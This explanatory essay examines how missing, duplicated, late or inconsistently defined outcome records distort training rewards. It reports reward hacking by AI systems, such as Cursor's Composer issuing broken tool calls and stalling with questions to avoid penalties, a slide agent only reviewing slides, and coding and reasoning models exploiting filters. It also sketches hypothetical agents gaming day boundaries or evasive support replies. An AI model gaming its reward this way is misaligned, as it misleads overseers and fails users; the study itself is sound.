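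If a pipeline drops missing outcomes, training favours actions that cause failures to go unrecorded, whereas if it counts them as failures, training avoids actions whose successes tend to go unrecorded, however good those actions are. For instance, a coding agent that works in the background for an hour is more likely to finish after the user has shut the laptop than one that returns a partial answer in two minutes. If missing outcomes count as failures, training could come to prefer the partial answer. This follows from the arithmetic, but no case of it has been published.

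An accurate log would mark the outcome as missing. If 86 of B's 1,000 sessions have no outcome and nobody knows why, B's true success rate is between 57.0% (if all 86 failed) and 65.6% (if all 86 succeeded). A's 60% falls inside that range, so the log can't show which method is better. An analyst can report that uncertainty, but a training algorithm needs a number for each record or has to leave the record out. Somebody therefore has to choose a rule for missing outcomes, often without thinking of it as a choice.

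*Singularity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems train other AI agents, contains an example of the second rule applied to outcomes that nobody observed. One entrant, the model MiniMax M3 working through the coding tool Codex, built a training system whose components reported a different identity from the one they had registered. Automatic health checks therefore cancelled 224 of its 455 trials. The entrant later trained on 72 recorded trials, including 26 cancelled ones that it gave a reward of zero, as if the agent had failed. On SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks, the trained model solved 9 tasks, compared with 33 for the untrained one. This drop can't be attributed to the false zeros alone, because the training data also left out the results of the agent's tool calls and came almost entirely from the untrained model.

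### Composer's broken tool calls

In the cases so far, the missing records misled people or could have misled a learner. Cursor's model, Composer, learned to exploit them. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, and sometimes the call is malformed and cannot run. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples with malformed calls before training. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to produce these calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

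Suppose a success is worth +1 and a failure −1 (Cursor has not published the real values). On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, a proper attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call is better, because the example is discarded and has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. On a task where Composer succeeds 70% of the time, a proper attempt averages +0.4, so a broken call is worse. The break-even point is a 50% success rate. We would therefore expect Composer to make broken calls on hard tasks and proper ones on easy tasks, which is what the engineers observed.

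It may seem odd that training can reinforce an example it never processes. What happens is that it pushes the alternative down. Give each action k a score z_k, called a logit, from which the policy calculates the action's probability π_k. When training processes a sample of action a, every logit changes by

Δz_k = step size · advantage · (1 − π_k) if k is the action taken, and
Δz_k = −step size · advantage · π_k if it is not.

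Suppose Composer makes a broken call 10% of the time on the hard task and a proper attempt 90% of the time, and the baseline is 0. An average attempt has an advantage of −0.6, so with a step size of 1 it lowers the logit for attempting by 0.06 and raises the logit for the broken call by 0.06. The broken call becomes more probable even though the calculation includes no broken calls.

Under other baselines too, a discarded record contributes nothing, just like a record whose reward equals the baseline, so the filter treats every broken call as an average performance. If the baseline is the average reward over all tasks, and that average has risen to +0.4, a broken call is better for the model than attempting the task whenever its chance of success is below 70%. A better model would then have more tasks that it benefits from avoiding.

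The result is different when training compares several attempts at one task. Suppose that, of ten attempts, two are broken calls that the filter discards, two succeed with a reward of +1, and six fail with a reward of −1. The eight remaining rewards average −0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. Each remaining attempt changes the logit of the broken call by −π times its advantage. The advantages add up to zero, so these changes cancel and the logit has no direct net change.

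The broken call's probability can still change, because the other logits change. Suppose the six failures all used one common approach and the two successes used a rarer one. Suppose also that the sample matches the current probabilities, which are 60% for the common approach, 20% for the rarer one, and 20% for the broken call. With a step size of 0.1, the update lowers the common approach's logit by 0.3 and raises the rarer one's by 0.3. For a change this small, lowering the common approach frees more probability than raising the rarer one takes up. The broken call gets a share of the difference and rises from 20% to about 22%. This gain is temporary, because once the successful approach becomes more common than the failing one, the same effect lowers the broken call's probability.

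Jackson and colleagues do not describe Composer's baseline in live training. It probably does not come from comparing several attempts at the same request, because a real user's request normally gets a single response.

Their fix was to keep the broken calls and count them as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call now gets a reward of −1, which is worse than −0.6, so a proper attempt has the higher expected reward on any task with some chance of success.

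### Questions in place of edits

Cursor's other exploit involved editing. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it can't lose reward for code it doesn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question.

A clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request, and Cursor wants Composer to ask some. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, Composer gained by asking another question no matter how rarely it edited. They write that without intervention the editing rate falls precipitously. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate was stable. They don't give the size of the decline or the details of the change.

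With rewards of +1 and −1, a risky edit earns −0.6 on average and a question earns 0, as with the broken call. There, the filter discarded evidence of a failure. Here the log was accurate, since Composer had made no edit, but the reward didn't account for the task the user still needed done. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which makes sense because a programmer who sees no suggestion simply keeps typing, whereas a user who asks an agent to fix a bug still has the bug if the agent makes no edit.

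*Learning to Present* (2026) reports a more extreme version from a simulated task in which a language model called tools to make presentations. Over the first 50 steps of the longer training run, the average reward was −0.95. It then climbed towards 0. After 300 steps, the model took two useful actions and spent its other 33 turns calling a tool that reviews the slides without changing them. After 1,000 steps, it called that tool on all 35 turns and produced no slides. Reviewing carried no penalty, while real attempts tended to lose points. This was a flaw in the reward design rather than a logging fault, but it would be hard to tell from success on a chart of the average reward.

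### Answers cut off at the length limit

The largest body of experiments on missing outcomes comes from training language models to reason. Developers limit the length of each answer, and a model that reaches the limit stops before giving a result. Nobody knows whether the result would have been right, so developers face the same choice between dropping the answer and counting it as a failure.

Penalising truncated answers is common practice, but it can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which adds noise to the reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training method, reports that excluding truncated answers from the update instead made training more stable and improved accuracy.

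The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found a problem with exclusion. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, in a setting where roughly 40% of answers initially hit the limit. They compared three rules:

- Truncated answers count as failures.
- Truncated answers have no effect of their own on the update, but they still count as failures in the group average.
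- Truncated answers are left out of both the update and the average.

When truncated answers were left out completely, accuracy among the finished answers rose throughout training, but overall accuracy fell and the model hit the limit more and more often. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking". The second rule gave results in between.

The report explains the conflict with a simple identity:

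overall accuracy = share of answers that finish × accuracy of those that finish.

Suppose 60% of answers finish and half of those are correct, so 30% of all answers are correct. If the share that finishes drops to 40% and 60% of those are correct, measured accuracy, which counts only finished answers, rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of all answers that are correct falls to 24%. Method B's measured result improved in the same way when its failures were not recorded.

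The growth in truncation is harder to explain. The developers compared each finished answer only with other finished answers to the same problem, so in the model with one logit per action, training would not directly raise or lower the logits of truncated answers. But a language model doesn't have a separate logit for each answer. If longer finished answers are more often correct, training probably makes answers longer in general, and some exceed the length limit without being penalized.

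Counting truncated answers as failures also introduces a bias. In the first 100 steps under that rule, overall accuracy rose mainly because more answers finished, while accuracy among the finished ones fell sharply before it recovered. The model had first learned to write shorter answers, which did little harm in this case. After this stage, answers given under a limit of 32,000 tokens averaged 5,400 tokens, down from 12,500, with about the same accuracy, and they grew longer again when the developers raised the training limit. Excluding truncated answers brought no advantage at 32,000 tokens, so the developers went back to counting them as failures.

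Which rule works better seems to depend on how many answers the limit cuts off. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested both at each stage of its training. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers were initially too long, exclusion helped noticeably. The benefit shrank at 16,000 tokens and was almost gone at 24,000. At 32,000, penalising was better, with 71.4% against 70.2% on competition mathematics problems from 2024 and 48.0% against 45.1% on programming problems. A tight limit cuts off many answers that would have reached a correct result, but an answer still unfinished at a generous limit is less likely to reach one, so counting it as a failure is more accurate. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) likewise found that at higher limits exclusion mostly removes unproductive answers. It also found that models trained with exclusion at a limit of 20,000 tokens tended to write longer answers.

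*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) varied the share of truncated answers excluded from a coding model's training. Answers grew towards the length limit faster as more truncated answers were excluded, and excluding 30% of them had nearly the same effect as excluding all. With full exclusion, performance peaked early and then declined. The best final results came from excluding a truncated answer only if it met further conditions, such as not being stuck in repetition. This is a sensible compromise, because repetition is evidence that the missing outcome would have been a failure.

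Answer length is convenient for such experiments because the developers can see exactly which answers are missing. When a team's pipeline drops events, the team can't tell which records are missing, so it can't choose between the rules.

### Filters in the training of agents

Cursor removed its filter, but similar ones are common in agent training, where broken attempts can crash the training program. *PyVision-RL* (2026) trains a model that works on images by writing Python code. It generates more attempts than it needs, then removes those that broke down because of a timeout, a failed program or an invalid image. As described, this filter is close to Composer's original rule. The paper reports no exploit, and accuracy and tool use both increased steadily during training. One possible reason is that the method compares attempts within a group, which removes the direct push toward broken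 attempts. The filter also catches some failures that the policy cannot easily produce at will.

*OpenSearch-VL* (2026) ignores only the part of an attempt after a fatal tool error, on the reasoning that nothing after the error makes sense. It also limits advantages on one side to protect the useful steps before the error. Whether an agent can exploit this depends on how much of the penalty remains. If an attempt that ends in a fatal error could never have a negative advantage, an agent about to fail would do better by causing such an error.

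*EmbodyAgent* (2026), which trains agents to act in simulated environments by running Python code, sorts its failures more carefully. If the code cannot be parsed, the system samples again, up to twice. If the code runs but produces an error, the record stays, with a penalty that puts it below an honest attempt. However, the system replaces a failed attempt that exceeds a million tokens, because it takes up too much memory. Only failures are replaced this way, so in principle a very long failure is penalized less than a short one. To exploit this, the agent would have to reach a million tokens without triggering another rule that ends an attempt after four errors, and the paper does not report that this happened. The final tests replace nothing, so such a habit should at least show up there.

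Failures can also go unrecorded when a program repairs them. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model repeatedly on 160 tasks to see whether it would keep what it had learned. In one existing setup, the software around the model responded to a malformed tool call with a hint and let the attempt continue. If the attempt then succeeded, training also reinforced the malformed call. Performance in this setup rose to about 70% but collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks.

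Liu and colleagues then ended any attempt that contained an invalid call and gave it a reward of zero before comparing it with the rest of its group. This run held for longer, reaching 74.5%, but at the 42nd pass it too began to collapse, with signs of malformed output. The rule checked each call only after a parser had translated the model's text into a command, and the parser silently corrected some mistakes. Of the 13 kinds of malformed output they tried, 6 passed the check. These earned the same reward as correct output, so training did not discourage them. When the researchers checked the raw text instead, the reward did not collapse and held at around 80%.

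The same training system also lost records because of delays. It discarded attempts that had begun more than four model updates earlier, because the model had changed too much since. A scheduling fault had piled up 186 requests on one machine while others had 8, and since training waited for every attempt in a group, one slow attempt could make the whole group too old. After Liu and colleagues spread the load, discards fell from 27 attempts per update to 0.8. Losing whole groups can change which tasks the model learns from, with slow tasks the most likely to disappear, but it does not favour one attempt over another on the same task.

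### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

Most training methods cannot represent a missing reward, so a pipeline has to drop the record or fill in a number. Research on monitored Markov decision processes adds a way to represent missing rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that the agent in such a process sees some rewards only under certain conditions, for example in places with measuring equipment, and may be able to predict or control when it sees them.

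Formally, the task has two parts, the environment and a monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. At every step the environment produces a true reward, and the monitor determines what the agent observes. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), the agent observes either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that the reward is unobservable. If a missing reward were recorded as 0 instead, the agent could not tell a lost event from a worthless result. The agent's goal includes the rewards it does not observe, so under this definition a failure still counts against it even if a broken tool call hides that failure.

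An agent that knows a reward is missing still doesn't know its value, and may have to give up some reward to find out. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that turns on monitoring, and it loses reward while monitoring is on. Many learning algorithms encourage exploration by assuming that anything untested is as good as possible. An agent using such an algorithm gives both coins the same high value, takes the nearer one and never learns that the other is better. To find the best policy, it first has to press the button, even though that looks like a waste at the time.

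A shopping or coding assistant could do the equivalent by asking a few users directly whether the task had worked, though this would annoy them. It helps only if the users who answer resemble those whose records went missing. According to the research on monitored processes, the learning task is hopeless if no action ever reveals the reward.

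## Events counted twice, late or on the wrong day

Clients usually protect events from loss by resending any that aren't confirmed. This creates a duplicate when the event arrived but the confirmation was lost, because the client can't distinguish that from a lost event. Twilio's *Delivering billions of messages exactly once* gives the example of a phone that loses its connection in a tunnel after Segment, Twilio's data-collection service, has processed some of its events. Snowplow's *Event's id duplicates a lot of times*, a forum thread about another tracking system, notes that such resends are fairly common at the edge of Wi-Fi range.

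Measured duplication rates are mostly low. About 0.6% of the events that reach Segment within four weeks are copies of earlier ones. The Mozilla developer mdroettboom measured 0.8% in a test version of Firefox for Android (*Glean submits pings with duplicate document ids*). Many of those copies arrived within five minutes of the original, and they came from 105 device models with no clear pattern.

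Duplicates can be rare overall but common on one platform. In *Investigation*, another Mozilla developer, janerik, looked for clients (installed copies of the browser) that sent the same message on more than one day. In November 2023, about 2.3% of Android clients did so each week for one common type of message, compared with 11.6% of iOS clients. In a sample of desktop clients, the rate was about 0.4%. janerik suspected that iOS lets an upload finish in the background but stops the app before it can delete the sent file. The figures come with a warning that nobody had checked them. A later count found that duplicates made up less than 1% of all messages, although about 15% of clients had sent some.

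### When only one method's successes arrive twice

Suppose method A again succeeds 60% of the time and method B 57%. B ends on a slow page, where the client often gives up waiting for the server's reply and resends the event. As a result, 6% of B's successes reach the log twice, while A's always arrive once. If the program adds up the success events for each request, B's average reward is 0.57 × 1.06 = 0.604, just above A's 0.60, and training moves towards B.

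The gap is only 0.4 points, so under the training rule used earlier, B needs about 1,050 updates to go from 10% to 90% of requests. If each update uses 100 sessions of each method, the log-odds would move 4.4 towards B over that period, give or take 2.3, so the drift is likely but not certain.

The overall duplicate rate would give little warning. While B handles 10% of requests, copies make up about 0.6% of all success events, which happens to match Segment's figure. By the time B handles 90%, they make up 5%.

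Duplicate events change what the system learns only if two conditions hold. The program must count events instead of checking whether at least one success arrived, since a duplicate doesn't change the result of that check. The duplicates must also favour one action over another. If an iPhone duplicates the successes of A and B at the same rate, both rewards grow by the same factor and A stays ahead. No documented case has turned up of a learner that came to prefer an action because its events arrived twice, so this example is derived from the arithmetic.

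### How identifiers fail

To recognise a copy, the server must store the identifiers of the events it has already processed. Storage is finite, so engineers must decide how long to keep them. Twilio guarantees that Segment will keep them for 24hours, though in practice it keeps them for around 170 days. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, matches advertising events by their general identifiers for 48 hours and purchases by their order numbers for up to 30 days.

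Mozilla once found a single client sending large numbers of messages under a few repeated identifiers. In *Drop duplicate telemetry submissions based on recent history of documentId*, the developer mreid proposed a filter to drop the duplicates. The version the team tested covered 256 minutes or about 27 million messages, whichever limit came first. That is long enough to catch duplicates from a client stuck in a loop, but it would miss a copy that an iPhone sends the next day.

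Google has a stronger reason to catch every copy, because it bills advertisers for clicks. *Photon* (Ananthanarayanan, Basker and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that joined each ad click to the search that produced it. Several data centres ran the system in parallel and at least two processed each click, so duplicates were routine. A worker program had to enter a click's identifier in a shared registry before writing the joined click to the output, and the registry rejected any identifier it already held.

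In early tests, this protection dropped real clicks from the output. When the registry accepted an identifier but its reply was lost on the network, the worker tried again, and the registry rejected the identifier as a duplicate. The engineers then added a token identifying the worker to each request so that the registry could recognise a retry, which cut the number of missing clicks by a factor of about 100. Photon also discarded any click older than the period covered by the registry's records, because it could not check whether the click was a duplicate. This rule suits billing, where losing a click is better than charging for it twice, but in training data it turns possible duplicates into missing events.

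Different events can also end up with the same identifier. According to Snowplow's *Duplicate event_id*, its tracker falls back on a weak random number generator in some old browsers and bots, which then give unrelated events the same identifier. Google's *Use a transaction ID to minimize duplicate conversions* lists simpler mistakes, such as a test value left in a shop's code, or a mistyped template variable that puts the same literal text in place of every order number. Google Ads may then count only the first order. But if it detects that many customers share one identifier, it may skip deduplication, so the same mistake can lower or raise the count.

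One sale can also be reported under two identifiers. Search Engine Land gives the example of a shop on Shopify, whose Google integration adds its own tracking. If the shop has also installed a tracking tag by hand, two programs report every sale. Google can match the reports only if the identifiers agree exactly, so an extra prefix or space prevents a match.

Sometimes the client creates several messages for one occurrence. A Mozilla developer who read the code for Firefox for Android concluded that one browser launch might queue between one and four messages. If each message has its own identifier, deduplication cannot remove the extras.

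Joining tables can multiply any duplicates left in the log. Snowplow's *dealing with duplicate event ids* warns that joining two tables on a repeated identifier matches every copy in one with every copy in the other. If the log contains two copies of a decision and two of its outcome, the join counts one success four times.

### Two real purchases counted as one

A team without reliable identifiers might deduplicate with a rule instead, such as counting at most one purchase per user per day. Suppose a shopping assistant can recommend a gadget or a sample pack of coffee. Of 100 customers who see the gadget, 60 buy it once. Of 100 who see the coffee, 50 buy the sample, and 20 of them come back the same evening for a large bag. The coffee leads to 70 purchases and the gadget to 60, but the rule reduces the coffee's count to 50, so training favours the gadget.

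The rule penalises any action that brings customers back on the same day. An assistant that controlled the timing could avoid the penalty by delaying its suggestion of the large bag until the next morning, when the second purchase would count. The customer would wait overnight for no reason. This example is also derived, not a reported case.

Google Ads has a setting with a similar effect. Advertisers define the customer actions they want counted, called conversion actions, and choose a counting method for each. The "One" option counts a single conversion per ad click, even if the customer makes several different purchases. Google recommends this option for leads such as contact forms, where a second submission usually adds nothing. For purchases, Google recommends counting every conversion and using transaction identifiers to remove duplicates.

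Many advertisers use the wrong setting. Ivitskiy (2026), in *Google Says Count a Lead Once*, examined 1,611 conversion actions in accounts that an advertising consultancy manages. Of the 227 actions for purchases and paid subscriptions, 34 counted only one conversion per click, so they could miss repeat business. Of the 558 actions for leads, 285 counted every conversion, so a person who submits a form twice can be counted as two leads. Ivitskiy thinks the likely cause is Google's default setting for website actions, which counts every conversion.

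### Bids based on broken counts

These settings matter because Google's Smart Bidding uses conversions to decide how much to bid in each ad auction. Duplicates did no harm in the example with methods A and B if they inflated both by the same factor, but even uniform duplicates distort bidding because they inflate the recorded sales and not the price of the clicks.

Suppose a sale is worth $40 to the advertiser and 5% of clicks lead to one, so a click is worth $2. If the log counts each sale 1.5 times on average, a click appears to be worth $3. The system can then buy clicks at $2.50 and report a profit on each, while the advertiser loses 50 cents per click.

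The factor of 1.5 comes from a real case, which the advertising consultant Rooijmans describes in *Please don’t make this tracking mistake*. He had left transaction identifiers out of the tracking, and many customers opened the confirmation page a second time, so Google Ads recorded an average of 1.5 conversions per transaction. He blames the error for faulty bids and poor results, but gives no figures for either. In *Saving ROAS with Data Exclusions*, Rooijmans describes a second incident, in which about 40% of a client's conversions were recorded at roughly 135% of their real value for three days. If the affected sales were otherwise typical, the recorded total was about 14% too high.

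Duplicates could also change whom the system bids for. Suppose 5% of one audience buys and nobody reopens the confirmation page, while 4% of another audience buys and half of those customers reopen it, which logs a second purchase. The logged rates are 5% and 6%, so the system would pay more for the audience that buys less. The published accounts don't show this happening. Ivitskiy, who had data on settings but not on conversions, writes that the study cannot show whether Smart Bidding sought out people who submit forms repeatedly.

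Google treats broken conversion records as a practical problem for bidding. Its *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (2021) introduced a tool that lets advertisers remove a period from the data that Smart Bidding uses. Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* recommends the tool for broken tracking, failed uploads and misplaced tags that produce wrong counts. Google also warns that a sudden rise or fall in the signals from a tracking tag can make a campaign's ads appear less often.

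The excluded period has to be longer than the fault. In the example from Google's *About data exclusions*, uploads fail from 15 to 18 October, and customers take five days to buy after clicking. A click on 10 October can lead to a purchase on the 15th that is missing from the log, so the advertiser should exclude clicks from 10 October onwards. If the fault affects a week or more of clicks, bidding may stay unsettled for one or two click-to-purchase cycles. Google generally advises against uploading the missing conversions afterwards, because the correction can also disturb the bids.

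This guidance is good evidence that bad records change what Smart Bidding does, but it includes no measurements. A bidding system that becomes erratic after an outage also has not necessarily learned to exploit anything.

### Outcomes that arrive after the window closes

As Google's five-day example shows, any system that learns from logs must decide how long to wait for an outcome. People may take a long time to act, and Google Ads may report a conversion up to 90 days after the click. Records can also arrive late. Mozilla's *Analysis Gotchas* explains that Firefox used to send its main usage message at the start of the next session, so if someone closed the browser for the weekend, Friday's data arrived on Monday.

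Mozilla later added a separate program to Firefox to send messages sooner. In 2017, Mozilla found that it received 95% of a day's data from current versions within two days, though some of its teams had been waiting ten days.

Delays can also differ between the groups being compared. According to *Main Ping Submission and Recording Delays by Channel*, which used data from a Tuesday in January 2017, Mozilla received 80% of messages from Nightly, an early test version of Firefox, within six hours of their creation. For the beta version, this took a little over 24 hours. A comparison after one day would have included more than 90% of Nightly's messages but less than 80% of beta's, making beta users look less active than they were.

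A short attribution window has the same effect on actions. Suppose a news site can show a clickbait headline or a long report. Readers who click on the clickbait do so at once, but many who open the report finish another article first.

| Attribution window | Click rate of the clickbait | Click rate of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5% | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 5% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 6% |

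The report gets more clicks in the end, but training favours the clickbait under both of the shorter windows.

The same bias appears temporarily if a learner uses rewards as soon as they arrive, because in the first minutes it has received nearly all of the clickbait's clicks and few of the report's. Agarwal and colleagues give fast clicks on clickbait as an example. Their Decision Service prevents the problem by withholding every decision from the learner for a fixed period, which was 10 minutes at MSN.

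The paper estimates the bias that the fixed wait prevents by using a day of MSN data and moving the clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the others, as if the service had released them immediately. The policy's estimated performance in training was then 1.3 times its performance on later test data. With a constant learning rate, which gives recent data more weight, the factor rose to 1.7. The learner had seen the popular articles' clicks early and partly forgot them as other data came in. This bias in the estimate was simulated, and the paper reports no policy that drifted towards fast clicks in production.

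The fixed wait gives all actions equal time, but it can be too short. In the table, a 10-minute wait still favours the clickbait permanently, because clicks that arrive later never count.

A longer wait also has drawbacks. The system has to store every open decision until the time is up, and its newest training data is always at least as old as the window. This delay matters a great deal on a news site. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and left it unchanged. Its click rate was 73% of a freshly trained policy's on the next day and 46% on the day after. A two-day window would count nearly every click, but the policy would be choosing today's news based on what readers clicked two days ago.

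Late outcomes also make new options look worse than they are. Suppose two advertisements each turn 4% of clicks into sales, and half of the sales take more than a day. If one has run for months and the other started yesterday, the first shows about 4% and the second about 2%. A learner that compares these rates would drop the new advertisement before its sales came in. The Decision Service avoids this by waiting the same length of time before judging each decision.

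### An editor's choice with the policy's probability

An outcome logged once and on time can still be credited to the wrong decision. This happened at MSN when editors locked a story into place but the log kept the probability of the article the policy had picked. Such overrides distorted the estimates in the simulation described earlier, and a small calculation shows why.

In MSN's setting, the policy picks its favourite of ten candidate articles with probability 0.703 and each of the others with probability 0.033. If editors lock in a story that 4% of readers click on, 1,000 page views produce 40 clicks. For about 28 of those clicks, the policy had picked its favourite, so each is divided by 0.703. For the other 12, it had picked another article, so each is divided by 0.033. The 40 clicks therefore count as about 400. The correct probability was 1, because every reader saw the locked story.

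If editors lock the story on a tenth of all page views, its estimated click rate over the whole log is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%. A story that editors never lock loses those page views, so its true rate of 8% is estimated as 7.2%. Training would therefore favor the locked story, even though readers click on the other one twice as often.

The Decision Service avoids the mismatch by logging the policy's own choice. But the click is still on the editors' story, so the pipeline also has to detect locked page views and exclude them from training. Excluding them is safe as long as the editors' decision to lock doesn't depend on what the policy picked.

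### A day that ends at 4 p.m.

Many products measure success by day, such as whether a user returns the next day. The program that computes such a metric needs a clock and a rule for when a day ends. Each Firefox message includes the times it was created and sent, both taken from the user's computer, and the server adds the time it arrived. A program that groups messages by arrival time would count the Friday session from the earlier example as activity on Monday.

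The computer's clock may also be wrong. Mozilla's analysis corrects for this by treating the difference between the recorded sending time and the server's arrival time as the clock's error. Suppose a computer's clock runs 20 minutes fast, and the browser creates a message at 10:00 and sends it at 10:30. The computer records these times as 10:20 and 10:50, and the server receives the message at 10:30. Without a correction, the delay between creation and arrival appears to be 10 minutes. Subtracting the clock's 20-minute error from the recorded creation time gives the correct delay of 30 minutes. This works only if the clock's error stays the same between creation and sending.

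An uncorrected clock error can push a click out of its attribution window. If a phone's clock is 20 minutes fast, a click one minute after the server's decision appears to come 21 minutes later, too late for a 10-minute window. The error is random if fast clocks are unrelated to the policy's choices. In the Mozilla ticket *Analysis of client clock skew*, frank asks whether clock errors differ between operating systems, machine types and parts of the world, but the ticket contains no results.

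A wrong rule for the end of the day can be easier to exploit than a wrong clock. Suppose an agent chooses when to send users in California a notification and gets a reward if they open the app the next day. The program starts each new day at midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is 4 p.m. Pacific Standard Time. If a user gets a message at 3.30 p.m. and opens the app at 4.10 p.m., the program records a next-day return, but it doesn't if the user gets the message at 9 a.m. and responds just as quickly.

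Suppose 20% of users respond soon after a message, half of them within 30 minutes, half of the rest in the next 30 minutes, and so on. Suppose also that the true next-day return rate is 33% for morning messages and 30% for afternoon messages, and that returning is independent of responding quickly. (The UTC boundary also moves ordinary evening visits, but assume that this affects all send times equally and leaves these rates unchanged.) If a message is sent at 3.30 p.m., half of the quick responses, or 10% of users, fall after the boundary. The recorded return rate is therefore 30% + 70% × 10% = 37%.

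| Time of message | Quick responses after 4 p.m. | Recorded next-day return | True next-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 a.m. | almost none | 33% | 33% |
| 2.00 p.m. | 6% | 31% | 30% |
| 3.00 p.m. | 25% | 33.5% | 30% |
| 3.30 p.m. | 50% | 37% | 30% |
| 3.55 p.m. | 89% | 42% | 30% |
| 4.05 p.m. | none count as next-day | 30% | 30% |

An agent that tries all hours of the day would shift its messages to the afternoon and then towards 4 p.m. The advantage disappears at 4 p.m. because a message sent then or later falls on the same UTC day as its quick responses. Recorded returns would rise from 33% to 42%, while true returns would fall from 33% to 30%.

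Whether the agent finds the times with higher recorded rates would depend on how it explores. An agent that starts at 9 a.m. and only moves its messages by a few minutes might stay in the morning, because the recorded rate is lower at 2 p.m. An agent that occasionally picks a random hour would find the higher-rate times quickly. This whole example is derived from the definition of the metric and is not a reported incident.

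From March to November, daylight saving time moves the boundary, midnight UTC, from 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. in California. On the first day of summer time, a message sent at 3.55 p.m. is 65 minutes before the boundary instead of 5, and its recorded return rate drops from 42% to 33%, although users behave as before. Further training would move the messages to just before 5 p.m. When the clocks go back in November, those messages would fall after the boundary, and the recorded rate would drop to 30% until the agent moved them back.

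If the agent schedules its messages in UTC, it loses no reward when the clocks change. A message at 23.55 UTC always goes out five minutes before the boundary, and users whose clocks change receive it an hour later in summer. In both versions the preferred local time moves by exactly an hour in California, but not in most of Arizona, which keeps the same time all year. A real preference for late-afternoon messages would be unlikely to differ between the two states in this way.

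## Metric definitions that change or differ between teams

In many companies, several programs compute a metric under the same name by different rules, and teams revise those rules as products change. Social Media Today noted in 2016 that a "view" meant three seconds of watching on Facebook, 30 seconds on YouTube, and a loaded clip on Snapchat. According to MarTech's *Facebook Upgrades Video Metrics To Track Duration Of Views & Audience Retention*, Facebook first reported how many people started a video, then redefined a view as at least three seconds of watching, including videos that play automatically as people scroll.

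The same metric can even have two definitions on one page. Facebook explained in *An Update on Metrics and Reporting* (2016) that "reach" for unpaid posts counted everyone whose feed had loaded the post, while "reach" for advertisements counted only people who had the ad appear on their screens. Facebook expected unpaid reach to fall by 20% on average when it adopted the stricter definition for both.

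Each of these rules is a reasonable way to count something, but a logging fault occurs when a training program uses one rule and the people responsible for the system believe it uses another.

### A column with an unknown reader

Suppose a support team keeps a table of customer tickets for its weekly report, with a column called "resolved". An engineer uses that column as the reward for training a new chat agent. A year later, the support team shortens the waiting period before a ticket counts as resolved from seven days to one, so that the report is ready sooner. The team tells the managers who read the report but not the engineer, because it doesn't know the training program exists. That night the program runs without an error, since the column still contains ones and zeros.

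In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues call a system an undeclared consumer if it uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that maintains the model. They observe that engineers take whatever signal is most convenient, especially near a deadline. They also warn against passing numbers between systems without describing what the numbers mean.

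The paper also describes unstable data dependencies, which are inputs whose behaviour changes over time, often because another team owns them. Even correcting an input can make predictions worse, because a model trained on a signal that was always too high has learned to allow for the error.

Sculley and colleagues wrote about predictions and input features, so applying their ideas to rewards is an extension, with one important difference. When an input changes its meaning, the model's predictions stop matching the recorded outcomes, and further training on the same outcomes can repair the damage. If the definition of the outcome changes instead, further training adapts the model to the new definition, so its predictions match the records again even though the system may now be optimizing for something nobody chose.

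The paper also describes hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews, so changing either one affects clicks on the other. For support tickets, the second system could be a router that sends each type of problem to the chat agent or to human staff, whichever has the higher resolved rate. If a lenient definition inflates the agent's rate, the router sends it more tickets. The staff receive the customers the agent failed to help, which lowers their rate, so the router sends the agent still more tickets.

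This loop is hypothetical. Sculley and colleagues base their argument on experience at Google and do not measure how often these problems occur.

### Silent for a day or settled for a week

Training and reporting can define the same metric differently from the start. Suppose a customer's app keeps crashing, and the chat agent can reply in two ways. The direct reply gives repair steps the customer can try at once. The evasive reply tells the customer to restart the phone and wait 48 hours.

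The agent's developers count a ticket as resolved if the customer writes nothing for 24 hours after the reply. The support managers count it as resolved unless the customer reopens it within seven days by reporting that the problem remains. If the customer sends thanks or asks a small question within the first 24 hours, the ticket fails the developers' definition but can still meet the managers'.

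| What 100 customers do | Direct reply | Evasive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Write nothing for seven days | 60 | 45 |
| Send thanks or a small question within 24 hours, and don't reopen | 15 | 5 |
| Reopen the ticket within 24 hours | 15 | 5 |
| Write nothing for 24 hours, then reopen within seven days | 10 | 45 |
| **Resolved by the developers' rule** | **70** | **90** |
| **Resolved by the managers' rule** | **75** | **50** |

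The evasive reply's resolved rate is 20 points higher than the other reply's under the developers' rule and 25 points lower under the managers' rule. With the simple training rule used earlier and a step size of 1, the agent goes from giving the evasive reply 10% of the time to 90% of the time in only 22 updates. Over those updates, the resolved rate rises from 72% to 88% under the developers' rule, which is used in training, and falls from 72.5% to 52.5% under the managers' rule.

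Before training, the two rates differ by only half a point, so someone comparing them would probably conclude that the definitions were interchangeable. Compared with the managers' rule, the developers' rule understates the direct reply by 5 points and overstates the evasive one by 40. These differences nearly cancel only because the agent still gives the direct reply most of the time.

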